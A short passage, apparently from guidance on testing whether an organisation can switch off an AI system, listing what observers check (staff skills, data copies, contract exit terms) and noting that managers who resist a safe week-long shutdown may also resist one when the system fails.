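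As well as measuring output, observers should check whether staff still know how to find the fault, whether the organisation holds its own copy of the data, and whether its contracts allow it to leave the supplier. They should also record who had the power to order the test and who tried to prevent it. If managers refuse to switch off an AI for a week under safe conditions, they may also refuse when it is failing.
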